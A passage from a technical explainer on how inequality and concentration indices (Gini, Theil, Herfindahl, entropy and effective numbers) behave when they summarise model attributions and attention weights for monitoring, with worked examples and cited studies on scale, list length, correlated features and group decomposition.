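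The effect depends on the size of the real scores. A floor of 0.001 leaves the index for (8, 1, 1) at 0.66 but lowers the index for (0.008, 0.001, 0.001) to 0.53. Inputs with weak attributions therefore tend to look more evenly spread than inputs with strong ones, even when the shares are the same. The problem is worse for long lists because the floor is added to every score. In a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a floor of 0.001 adds about 3 to the total.

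### Counting scores above a threshold

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, report both a count and a Gini coefficient. They tested whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally good for text about men and women. They fine-tuned five language models on several classification tasks, applied six attribution methods, and compared the explanations for male and female inputs. Two of their three datasets, GECO and Stereotypes, contain pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. The third, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants.

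Their "sparsity" is the fraction of tokens whose score is at least 0.1 in magnitude. Like Bhatt and colleagues, they prefer explanations with few important tokens, but they consider a sparsity of zero undesirable because it means every token scored low. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this fraction depends on the overall size of the scores.

The two measures often disagreed about whether a gender gap existed. The table shows the percentage of runs with a statistically significant gap:

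| Dataset | Gini coefficient | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| GECO | 70% | 49.5% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 57% |
| Stereotypes | 68% | 40% |

The Gini coefficient and sparsity sometimes disagreed completely. When the researchers explained BERT with plain gradients on one version of GECO, the Gini coefficient showed a significant gap in all five training runs, while sparsity showed no significant gap in any of them. With the smaller TinyBERT on COMPAS, the Gini coefficient showed a gap in two runs and sparsity in all five.

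These results don't prove that overall size caused the disagreement. A count also ignores any change that doesn't move a score across the threshold, and it can take only a few values in a short sentence, which makes small gaps harder to detect. Still, two people auditing explanations, each using only one of these measures, could reach opposite conclusions.

### Positive and negative scores

When some scores are negative, an analyst can divide by the total magnitude, as in the credit example, or by the net total.

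Dividing by the total magnitude keeps the shares between 0 and 1 but hides cancellation between positive and negative attributions. The credit applicant's shares would be the same if all five attributions were positive, although the output would then move by 2.0 instead of 1.0. A simple remedy is to also record the absolute value of the net total divided by the total magnitude. This ratio doesn't depend on units. It is 1 when all the attributions have the same sign and close to 0 when they nearly cancel. For the applicant, it is 0.5.

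Dividing by the net total is much riskier. If debt counted for −1.39 instead of −0.4, the net total would be 0.01, income's share would be 100 and debt's would be −139. The Herfindahl index, which should never exceed 1, would be 30,721. If debt counted for −1.41, the net total would be −0.01 and every share would change sign. With Integrated Gradients, the net total is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's, so the shares become this unstable whenever the two scores are about the same.

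Economists have the same difficulty with households that report losses. A post on Statalist (2007), a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, repeats an example from a 1982 article by Chau-Nan Chen and colleagues. For ten households with incomes of −500, −300, −300, −100, 200, 300, 300, 400, 500 and 500, the ordinary formula gives a Gini coefficient of 1.94. Using the absolute values of the incomes instead gives 0.21.

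*On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered* (Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, 2015) studies how to rescale the coefficient when some values are negative. One way to keep it at or below 1 is to compare the signed incomes but divide by the total magnitude, which gives 0.57 here. Applied to attributions, this doesn't measure how evenly a model relies on its features, because scores of +1 and −1 would count as highly unequal even though the model depends equally on both features. A monitor of reliance should normally use magnitudes and record the cancellation separately.

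### Absolute indices

Economists who don't accept scale invariance have an alternative. An absolute, or translation-invariant, index stays the same when every amount rises by the same sum:

I(x_1 + c, …, x_n + c) = I(x_1, …, x_n)

The variance has this property. So does the absolute Gini, which is the ordinary coefficient multiplied by the mean. For the lists above, the indices compare as follows:

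| Attributions | Herfindahl | Gini | Absolute Gini | Scores of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 1.56 | 3 |
| 9, 2, 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 3 |
| 0.008, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.0016 | 0 |

The absolute Gini ignores the noise floor and separates the strong list from the weak one, but it would rise fiftyfold if the lender switched to points.

The choice between relative and absolute measures is partly political when the amounts are incomes, because doubling every income doubles the gap in dollars between rich and poor. Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist". Most researchers use relative measures, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*.

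Absolute measures also have odd consequences. Developing Economics' *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017) gives an example from the economist S. Subramanian. In one situation, one person has nothing and another has $1 million. In a second, one has $1 million and the other has $2 million. The absolute gap is the same, but few people would call the two situations equally unequal. Similarly, an absolute index gives (7, 0, 0) and (107, 100, 100) the same value, although the first model depends on one feature and the second depends on all three. An absolute index is therefore a poor test of whether a model relies on a single input.

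Relative indices can also move in an unexpected direction because their denominator changes. Cowell and Flachaire (2018) point out that when one income moves away from equality, an index that divides by the mean may fall. For example, if the scores are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the middle one, which equals the mean, rises to 7, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.36 to 0.33. The absolute Gini stays at 2, and the mean log deviation rises. Cowell and Flachaire single out these two measures as free of the anomaly. A fall in a relative index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the largest attribution has shrunk.

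Kolm also proposed "centrist" indices, which *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* describes as compromises between the relative and absolute approaches. A simple version divides the absolute Gini by the mean plus a constant. With a constant of 0.1, the result is 0.45 for (8, 1, 1) and 0.015 for (0.008, 0.001, 0.001), so lists of very small scores no longer look concentrated. The engineer has to choose the constant in the units of the scores, and choose it again if the units change.

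### Detecting altered images from the spread of raw scores

In an early test of an absolute measure, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019, *ML-LOO*) used it to detect adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They scored each pixel value by feature ablation, setting it to zero and measuring the change in the predicted class's probability. They then calculated the interquartile range of these signed scores, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This range tended to be larger for adversarial images, so they flagged images whose range exceeded a threshold.

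The interquartile range is translation-invariant, but multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the interquartile range by ten. It also violates the transfer principle. For the scores 1 to 9, the quartiles are 3 and 7, so the interquartile range is 4. Moving 1 from the 8 to the 9 leaves it at 4, and moving 1 from the 7 to the 9 lowers it to 3. It would still be 4 if the top score were 900 instead of 9, so it can't be used to detect that a single pixel dominates.

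Thresholding this range worked for images close to the classifier's decision boundary but not for attacks that made the classifier confident in its wrong answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated the range for neurons inside the network. Because neurons differ in scale, the team combined the ranges using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images.

On new images from the same attacks, the detector's AUROC was mostly between 0.96 and 1.00. It was lower in harder tests. After training on attacks with mixed confidence, the detector had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77 on two sets of low-confidence attacks. After training on one attack, it had an AUROC of 0.80 on a simpler attack called FGSM and caught only 4% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

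Later results were weaker. In *Segmentation Fault*, Al Bared and Nassar (2021) rebuilt the method for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using magnitudes instead of signed scores. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 with the predicted class alone and from 0.76 to 0.98 with thousands of neurons.

In 2024, Bhusal and colleagues tested a version that needs no examples of attacks. It uses Integrated Gradients, which Yang and colleagues had found less effective than ablation. The average AUROC was 0.90 on handwritten digits, but 0.51 and 0.61 for two networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 and 0.47 for two on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

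Reversing the sign of the scores would not fix the measure. On one ImageNet network, the AUROC was 0.15 for an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and 0.74 for the strongest version of another attack, PGD. Reversal would change these to 0.85 and 0.26, so an engineer would have to know the attack in advance to choose the right sign.

Bhusal and colleagues' own detector adds random noise to an image and measures the total change in its attributions and the change in the model's output. It averaged 0.87 and 0.79 on the two ImageNet networks. The size of the attribution change was useful, but adversarial images changed more than natural ones on the digit data and less on CIFAR-10.

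Yang and colleagues credited their results to a "scaling difference" between the scores of natural and adversarial images. They compared the interquartile range only with two other absolute measures, the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, so their experiments can't show how much of the signal came from larger scores and how much from a different distribution of shares. Repeating the test after dividing each image's scores by their total magnitude would separate the two.

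The results of AmI, another detector from the same period, can depend heavily on a constant that someone has to tune. Guanhong Tao and colleagues introduced AmI in 2018. It strengthens the neurons that respond to recognisable facial features and flags a face if the prediction then changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) found that it caught 19% of one type of attack at the default strength and 97% after tuning. The original test set contained no natural images, so it could not reveal false alarms. At one setting Ma and Ye tried, AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

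### When to log the total

When a monitor summarises attributions from one model, one attribution method and one output unit, it should log the total magnitude beside a relative index. Together, the two numbers preserve everything an absolute index would have shown. For example, multiplying the Gini coefficient by the total and dividing by the number of features gives the absolute Gini. An engineer can't tell from an absolute index alone whether the scores grew or became less even.

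The total also shows when to disregard the relative index. If the total falls to the level that noise alone produces, the monitor should report "too weak to summarise" instead of a Gini coefficient. For methods that use sampling, an engineer can estimate that level by running the method repeatedly on the same inputs. The net total is not a substitute. With Integrated Gradients, it is just the difference between the output and the reference output, which the monitor can calculate directly.

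An alarm on the total needs a baseline from the same system. It should respond to both rises and falls, because the direction of the change differed between datasets and attacks. For attention, the equivalent measure is the length of each head's output, compared with that head's usual length or with other heads in the layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared heads within a layer because raw lengths vary so much across layers. In one Llama model, a value vector with a length of 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the twenty-eighth.

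When models' outputs have different units, an engineer can compare their relative indices but not their total attributions. The engineer still needs to check that each model's scores are large enough to summarise.

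## What happens when the number of tokens or features changes?

Dividing by the total removes differences in units, but lists of attributions can also differ in length. A chatbot may answer one question from a 100-token prompt and the next from a 1,000-token document, and a lender may add columns to its credit model. Some indices change with length alone, so they can set off an alarm when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

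Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally among five of the 100 tokens in its context and gives the rest none. We can lengthen the context by adding 900 tokens that also get no attention, or we can copy all 100 tokens and have the head divide its attention equally among the original five and their copies.

| Index | 5 of 100 tokens | 5 of 1,000 (ignored tokens added) | 10 of 200 (every token copied) |
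|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Theil index | 3.00 | 5.30 | 3.00 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Effective number | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Adding ignored tokens raises the Gini coefficient and the Theil index but doesn't change entropy, the Herfindahl index or the effective number. Copying the list changes those three but not the Gini coefficient or the Theil index.

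The difference matters for short lists too. If the lender adds five columns that the credit model doesn't use, our applicant's Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.70, while the effective number stays at 3.08.

### Why no index can ignore both changes

No index that satisfies the transfer principle and scale invariance can ignore both copying and added zeros. This follows from the second theorem by Hurley and Rickard, which we applied to the list 1, 3. The same steps work for any list of n units that are not all zero. We make n + 1 copies, divide each value in one copy equally among the matching units in the others, and scale the result back to the original sizes. The emptied copy leaves n zeros, so the result is n copies of the original list with one zero added to each. If the index ignores copying, only the division changes it. The division raises the index, so adding a zero must raise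 it too.

If added zeros lengthen a list from n units to m, the gap between the Gini coefficient and 1 is multiplied by n/m, and the Theil index rises by log(m/n). In the example above, the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005 and the Theil index rises by log 10, or 2.30. An engineer who records n can convert the Theil index into entropy, or the Gini coefficient into the Hall-Tideman index, both of which added zeros don't change.

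The right index depends on what the monitor is for. A concentration index suits monitoring a support chatbot that bases an answer on one sentence of a manual, because an error in that sentence does the same damage whether the manual has ten pages or a hundred. An inequality index is better for measuring how selective an attention head is, because picking five tokens out of 1,000 is more selective than picking five out of 100.

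### Separating fewness from unevenness

The Herfindahl index depends on both the number of units and how uneven they are, and a short calculation separates the two. The mean share is 1/n, and the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

variance = (1/n) Σ s_i² − 1/n²

The squared coefficient of variation, CV², is the variance divided by the squared mean. Dividing by 1/n² gives:

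CV² = n Σ s_i² − 1

The sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl index, so:

Herfindahl = (1 + CV²)/n

For the credit applicant, CV² is 0.625, so the Herfindahl index is (1 + 0.625)/5 = 0.325. For the attention head, CV² is 19 with 100 tokens and 199 with 1,000. The Herfindahl index is 0.20 in both cases because the greater unevenness exactly offsets the greater number of tokens.

An engineer can use this identity to find out why an alarm went off. Suppose a head's Herfindahl index falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the context has grown from 100 to 200 tokens, CV² is still 19, and the longer context accounts for the whole fall. If the context still has 100 tokens, CV² has fallen from 19 to 9, so the head is spreading its attention more evenly.

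Bajo and Salas (1999), in *Inequality Foundations of Concentration Measures*, studied the link between inequality and concentration for the whole Hannah-Kay family. Substituting the generalized entropy formula into the Hannah-Kay formula gives:

HK(α) = n × [1 + α(α − 1) GE(α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Each effective number is therefore the number of units, n, reduced by a factor that depends only on inequality. At α = 2, it equals n/(1 + CV²). As α approaches 1, it approaches n × e^(−Theil).

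### Normalised entropy is stable in neither case

Dividing entropy by log n makes the maximum 1 for every list length n, but lower values still depend on n. For example, the list (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a normalised entropy of 0.50. Repeating the list and rescaling it to sum to 1 raises the value to 0.67, while adding four zeros to the original list lowers it to 0.33.

Copying a list moves its normalised entropy towards 1. Normalised entropy equals 1 − Theil/log n, and copying increases log n but leaves the Theil index unchanged. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) has a normalised entropy of 0, but a list made of a thousand copies of it has one of 0.83, even though three-quarters of its values are still zero.

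Researchers nevertheless use this measure to compare lists of different lengths. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on tasks such as translation and estimated each layer's importance for the task. They used normalised entropy to summarise how importance was spread across layers, and wrote that this makes models of different depths comparable.

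The study included GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and Llama-2-7B, which has 32. If a quarter of the layers shared all the importance equally, normalised entropy would be 0.44 for GPT-2 Small and 0.60 for Llama-2-7B. If exactly three layers shared it equally in each model, the values would be 0.44 and 0.32. The study's actual values range from 0.40 to 0.74, so depth alone could explain much of the difference between two models.

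The paper's main comparison avoids this problem because it is between two lists from the same model, each with one entry per layer. Dividing by log n therefore can't affect which list has the lower entropy. In every model and task, importance had a lower normalised entropy than the changes that fine-tuning made to attention.

### Longer contexts can spread attention

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so in an ordinary transformer every added token takes some attention from the others. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured the effect in small language models they had trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens. For each of 100 passages, they recorded the attention of the last 16 tokens, then added more of the earlier text and measured the same tokens again.

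In the model with ordinary full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 with 8,192 tokens to 7.07 with 65,536, an increase of 2.63. If the heads had put no attention on the extra text, entropy would not have risen. If they had spread attention over it as though it were seven more copies of the original text, entropy would have risen by log 8, or 2.08. Attention therefore spread out faster than the context grew. The exponentials of the two means give effective numbers of about 85 and 1,180 tokens, a fourteenfold increase for eight times as much text.

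Switching to another index wouldn't have removed the drift. Calculated from the same figures, normalised entropy rose from about 0.49 to 0.64, and the Theil index fell from about 4.57 to 4.02.

The model also stopped finding information as the text got longer, so the drift wasn't just a measurement problem. When the researchers hid a fact in the text and asked for it, accuracy fell from 100% with 8,192 tokens to 1% with 65,536. Sharpening the attention weights by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the token's position halved the rise in entropy and restored accuracy to 100% at the longer length. A monitor that removed the whole effect of length from its readings would have hidden this failure.

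Hu and colleagues also tested three sparse designs, in which each token attends mainly to selected blocks of the text. DashAttention selects a variable number of blocks, while Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS select a fixed number. All four models in the table use the same method of encoding token positions:

| Attention design | Mean entropy change, 8,192 to 32,768 tokens | Accuracy at 8,192 | Accuracy at 32,768 |
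|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 100% | 75% |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 85% | 13% |
| NSA | 0.22 | 89% | 25% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |

NSA's entropy hardly changed, but its accuracy collapsed because it often selected the wrong blocks. With 32,768 tokens, at least one NSA layer ranked the block containing the fact first in only 6% of cases, compared with 100% for HiLS. Entropy can't detect this failure because it doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention.

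HiLS comes close to the case of added zeros because each token attends to at most about 2,500 others, however long the text is. When the text grew from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, entropy changed by only 0.20 on average, while the Theil index must have risen by about 2 because log n rose by 2.08. For a model with a fixed limit like this, entropy and the Herfindahl index will therefore vary less with text length than the Gini coefficient or the Theil index.

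### Early and late tokens in one response

Within a single response, each new token can also attend to more tokens than the one before it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore used normalised attention entropy in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a study of how language models learn to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning. They calculated it for every token in a response, called the lowest 20% "anchors" and the highest 20% "explorers", and trained models on each group separately. Training on anchors was stable, but five of the eight runs on explorers collapsed.

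Ranking tokens only against others in the same response avoids comparisons between long and short responses, but later tokens can still attend to more tokens than earlier ones. A token that attends equally to 20 others has a normalised entropy of 0.57 when it can attend to 200 tokens and 0.33 when it can attend to 8,000.

The researchers therefore compared the two groups under four versions of the measure:

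| Version of entropy | Which group draws on more tokens? | Which group attends to more distant tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Explorers | Anchors, slightly |
| Raw | Explorers | Explorers, by a wide margin |
| Raw, first 512 tokens of the response only | Explorers | Explorers, by a smaller margin |
| Raw, 256 largest weights only | Explorers | Little difference |

The finding about the number of tokens held in all four versions, but the finding about distance reversed. Raw entropy can be higher late in a response, where there is also more distant text to attend to. Normalising can bias the result in the opposite direction, because it gives a late token a lower value for attending to the same number of tokens. The researchers concluded that attention entropy shows how many positions a token draws on and shouldn't be used to measure distance.

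Restricting the data also has drawbacks. Responses could run to 8,192 tokens, so the first 512 may be a small part of the whole. Keeping only the 256 largest weights limits the entropy to log 256, or 5.55, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gets the same value as one that spreads it evenly over 256. The team also tried using only the first 256 visible positions. Explorers still had higher entropy than anchors, but with a long prompt this version covers only part of the question and none of the model's reasoning.

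Position doesn't fully explain the difference between anchors and explorers. Models trained on only the first 20% of each response learned almost nothing. Those trained on only the last 20% did better, but still much worse than models trained on every token.

A monitor can reduce the effect of length by keeping a separate baseline for each range of context lengths. Within a narrow range, entropy, normalised entropy and the Theil index rank inputs almost identically, so the choice among them matters less. An engineer can estimate the normal drift between ranges by adding earlier text and measuring the same final tokens again, as Hu and colleagues did. Checking accuracy at each length would also show whether the baseline for long inputs already includes failures.

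### When only some units split

Copying changes every unit in the same way, but in practice some units split while others stay whole. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to one word and 0.25 to each of two others. If the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, splits the first word into two pieces with 0.25 each, all four tokens have equal weight. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0 and the effective number rises from 2.67 to 4, although each word still receives the same share of attention.

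Neither replication invariance nor indifference to added zeros prevents this, because only one unit has split. The engineer has to add up the weights of each word's pieces before calculating the index.

One-hot encoding causes a similar problem in tables. It turns a category into several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Suppose the lender replaces the column for existing debt with four columns, one for each range of debt. Our applicant is in the highest range and the reference applicant is in the lowest, so they differ in both of those columns. Debt's attribution of −0.4 might become −0.3 for the highest range and −0.1 for the lowest, with zero for the two in between.

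The Gini coefficient then rises from 0.40 to 0.58, mainly because the list has gained two zeros, while the Herfindahl index falls from 0.325 to 0.31 because debt's share has split. Yet the applicant's score is the same, and debt still contributes −0.4. Adding up the signed attributions of the four columns restores both original values.

### When features carry the same information

Two features can also overlap without coming from the same original column. In lending data, annual income and debt-to-income ratio typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). A model can make similar predictions by relying mainly on either feature, and the random seed used in training may determine which.

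Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model attributes more to one feature than to another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

For the proof, suppose one training run produces a model that attributes more to income, and another produces one that attributes more to the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable attributions in 68%.

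An anonymous index avoids part of this problem because it stays the same when two features swap attributions. The index still depends on how unevenly the model divides credit between them, which varies by model type. Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the others. A random forest trains its trees independently and divides the credit almost equally.

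In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. When two features are correlated, this method favours whichever it uses first. In the researchers' idealised formula, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.26 times as much when ρ is 0.9. In their experiments, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.99 times as often as the other when each tree had one split, and 1.30 times as often when trees were three levels deep.

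Suppose two correlated features together hold 0.60 of the attributions, and two unrelated features hold 0.20 each. Rounding the ratio for one-split trees to 2 gives the following results:

| Model | Shares | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.60, 0, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.27 |
| Gradient boosting, one-split trees | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.57 |
| Random forest | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.85 |

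All three models give the correlated pair the same total, but the Lasso model looks much more concentrated. An engineer who replaced a Lasso model with a random forest might wrongly conclude that the new model draws on more kinds of information.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over models trained with different seeds. They report that with at least 25 models, rankings flip less than 1% of the time. The average gives similar features equal credit, which helps an analyst who wants to know what this type of model generally learns, but it is less suitable for monitoring a single deployed model. Averaging two Lasso models that kept different members of the pair would give an effective number of 3.85, although each model has 2.27.

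### Scoring only unique information

Another approach is to give a feature credit only for information that similar features don't provide. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, compare each feature with a small group of closely related features, which they call its neighbourhood. If U is the information that the feature adds about the model's output once we know its neighbours, and B is the information in the neighbours alone, the score is:

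C = 2U/(2U + B)

The score runs from 0, when the feature adds nothing, to 1, when its neighbours carry no information. If two columns are exact duplicates and each is in the other's neighbourhood, both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues point out that statistical dependence alone can't show which of the two is the original. A monitor that summarised these scores could therefore miss the model's most important information because two columns contained it.

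The scores also don't work as shares of a total, because each has its own denominator. A feature that adds 0.001 bits scores 1 if its neighbours carry none, while a feature that adds 1 bit scores only 0.5 if its neighbours carry 2 bits. A Gini coefficient of such scores wouldn't show how the model distributes its reliance.

The method is more useful for finding redundant columns before choosing the units. In tests, it showed its clearest advantage on data with deliberately added near-duplicates. Comparisons with other methods on real data gave mixed results. It also gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, so it can't flag individual inputs.

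### Counting similar units together

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count species, since ten similar beetles represent less variety than ten very different animals. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of effective numbers that takes similarity into account, in *Measuring diversity*. The member of the family that corresponds to the Herfindahl index is:

D = 1 / Σ_i Σ_j s_i Z_ij s_j

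Here Z_ij is the similarity between units i and j, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), so Z_ii = 1. If all the units are completely different, D equals the ordinary effective number.

In the three-model example, giving the correlated pair a similarity of 1 makes D 2.27 for every model. A similarity of 0.8 gives 2.27 for Lasso, 2.45 for gradient boosting and 2.48 for the random forest, compared with 2.27, 3.57 and 3.85 without the adjustment. The same formula handles word pieces and one-hot columns. When all the scores are positive, a similarity of 1 has the same effect as adding the scores together.

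Adding zeros doesn't change this measure, and neither does copying, provided the engineer records each copy as identical to its original. This doesn't contradict Hurley and Rickard's theorem, because the measure violates the transfer principle. Moving share between two identical units leaves D unchanged, however unequal their shares are. The measure also isn't anonymous, since it depends on which units hold the shares.

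The engineer has to supply a similarity for each pair of features or tokens, and changing these similarities changes D even when the attributions stay the same. This is easier for features than for tokens, because a credit model with 20 features has only 190 pairs, while a context of 1,000 tokens has 499,500. For numerical features, the absolute correlation in the training data is a reasonable starting point for the similarity. However, two features that usually move together can diverge for an unusual applicant, such as someone with a high income and very large debts. A model that relies on income will then behave differently from one that relies on the debt ratio, even if D is the same for both.

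## Can the total be split to show where the problem lies?

Grouping related units can also help an engineer find out why the total rose. Suppose a model answers questions about X-rays, and the Theil index of its attention rises. The model may be giving more attention to the question and less to the image. Or it may be dividing its attention between the two as before, but focusing most of the image's share on one corner. These faults need different repairs, but both can raise the total by the same amount.

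### Which indices split exactly

An index is additively decomposable if, for any way of sorting the units into groups:

I = I_between + Σ_g w_g I_g

I_g is the index for group g on its own, and the weight w_g depends only on the sizes and totals of the groups. To find I_between, we replace every unit's value with its group's average and calculate the index for the new list. I_between is therefore the unevenness that would remain if all units within each group had the same value.

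In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks (1980) derived every additively decomposable index under fairly weak conditions. If the index must also be scale-invariant, only the generalized entropy family remains.

The weights depend on the parameter α. If v_g is the group's fraction of the units and S_g is its share of the total:

w_g = v_g^(1 − α) × S_g^α

The weight is therefore v_g for the mean log deviation (α = 0) and S_g for the Theil index (α = 1). Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, proved that these are the only two decomposable indices whose weights always add up to the same constant. With any other α, the within-group part isn't a true average of the groups' values.

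Relaxing this condition admits few additional indices. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that each group's size, mean and index value determine the total. He proved, without assuming differentiability, that any such index is a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable one. The Atkinson indices meet this weaker condition, but the Gini coefficient doesn't.

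For attributions, the Theil index is usually the practical choice, because a single share of zero makes the mean log deviation infinite. In the credit example, we can put income and years in the job in an "earnings" group, and the other three features in a "borrowing" group:

| Part | Share of attributions | Theil index inside the group | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0.65 | 0.153 | 0.099 |
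| Borrowing | 0.35 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Between the groups | | | 0.127 |
| Total | | | 0.276 |

The difference between the two groups accounts for 46% of the total, and the unevenness inside them for the rest.

### Why the Gini coefficient leaves a remainder

For a list of shares, the Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of units, divided by the number of units. The applicant's five features form ten pairs, whose gaps add up to 2.00, so the coefficient is 0.40. Pairs within the same group contribute 0.13, and pairs from different groups contribute 0.27.

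But if we replace each feature's share with its group's average, the pairs from different groups contribute only 0.25. The remainder of 0.02 arises because debt has a larger share (0.20) than years in the job (0.15), even though debt's group has the lower average. Averaging subtracts this gap from the gaps in the other direction, while the Gini coefficient counts every gap as positive. The remainder is zero if every feature in one group has a larger share than every feature in the other.

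Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, traces the three-part split to Pyatt in 1976 and credits Mookherjee and Shorrocks with showing in 1982 that the remainder is hard to interpret economically. Lambert and Decoster, in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More*, show that when all incomes in the poorer of two groups rise by the same proportion, the remainder grows, reaching its maximum when the two groups have the same mean. The remainder on a dashboard could therefore change just because the average weights of text and image tokens had moved closer together.

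The Gini coefficient can also move in the wrong direction. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, describes a property called subgroup consistency. If inequality rises in one group and doesn't fall in any other, while group sizes and means stay the same, total inequality should rise. The Gini coefficient lacks this property, as a list of five attributions illustrates:

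| | Text tokens | Image tokens | Gini, text only | Gini, all tokens | Theil, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 4, 10 | 8, 8 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| After | 1, 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.133 |

The attributions of the text tokens have become less even, and nothing else has changed. The overall Gini coefficient falls because two of the text tokens now have attributions much closer to those of the image tokens. An engineer who watched only the overall coefficient would conclude that the model's reliance had become less concentrated.

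*Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient* (Heikkuri and Schief, 2026) splits the coefficient into two parts that add up exactly, so a monitor that already uses the Gini coefficient no longer has to report a remainder. The split is the only one that satisfies the paper's axioms. It doesn't contradict Shorrocks's theorems, because the coefficient still can't be calculated from the groups' sizes, means and Gini coefficients alone. In the example of five attributions, one of the two parts must fall even though the groups' averages are the same and neither group has become more even.

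Analysts can also split any index exactly with Shapley values, by treating each source of inequality as a player in a game. Komarova cautions that the resulting parts are average marginal effects, not measures of inequality between and within groups in the usual sense.

### Splitting the Theil index by groups of tokens

The Theil index splits exactly because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Let p_i be token i's share of its own group's attention, so that s_i = S_g × p_i, and let n_g be the number of tokens in the group. Then:

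n s_i = (S_g / v_g) × (n_g p_i)

Putting this into the formula for the Theil index, Σ s_i log(n s_i), gives one sum for each factor:

Theil = Σ_g S_g log(S_g / v_g) + Σ_g S_g Theil_g

The first sum compares each group's share of the attention with its share of the tokens. It is zero only when these shares match for every group. The second is the average of the groups' own Theil indices, weighted by each group's share of the attention.

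Entropy has a similar identity, called the chain rule or grouping rule:

H = H_groups + Σ_g S_g H_g

H_groups is the entropy of the group shares, and H_g is the entropy inside group g. The two identities are equivalent once we know the group sizes, since the Theil index is log n − H. But the between-group part of entropy is highest when the groups have equal shares, while that of the Theil index is zero when each group's share is proportional to its size. Suppose an input has 900 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and each group receives half the attention. The entropy between the groups is then at its maximum, log 2 or 0.69. The Theil index between them is 0.51 because the average text token gets nine times as much attention as the average image token. Entropy is better for checking whether the image as a whole gets enough attention, and the Theil index is better for checking whether a group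 gets more attention than its share of the tokens.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) uses the chain rule to split the entropy of a language model's written reasoning into a "scaffold" part and a "content" part. It also shows how to divide a change in that entropy between the two parts when a group's weight and internal entropy both change. The content part is the change in the content group's internal entropy multiplied by the average of the group's old and new weights, and the scaffold part is the rest.

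The same arithmetic works for the Theil index. Suppose a group's share of the attention falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while its internal Theil index rises from 0 to 2. Its contribution rises from 0 to 0.4. The greater unevenness inside the group adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the group's smaller share subtracts 0.1. The calculation is exact for one context measured twice, but not for figures already averaged over many contexts.

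### A change hidden behind an attention sink

Attention heads often give most of their attention to a token that carries little information, usually the first one. Researchers call this token an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models.

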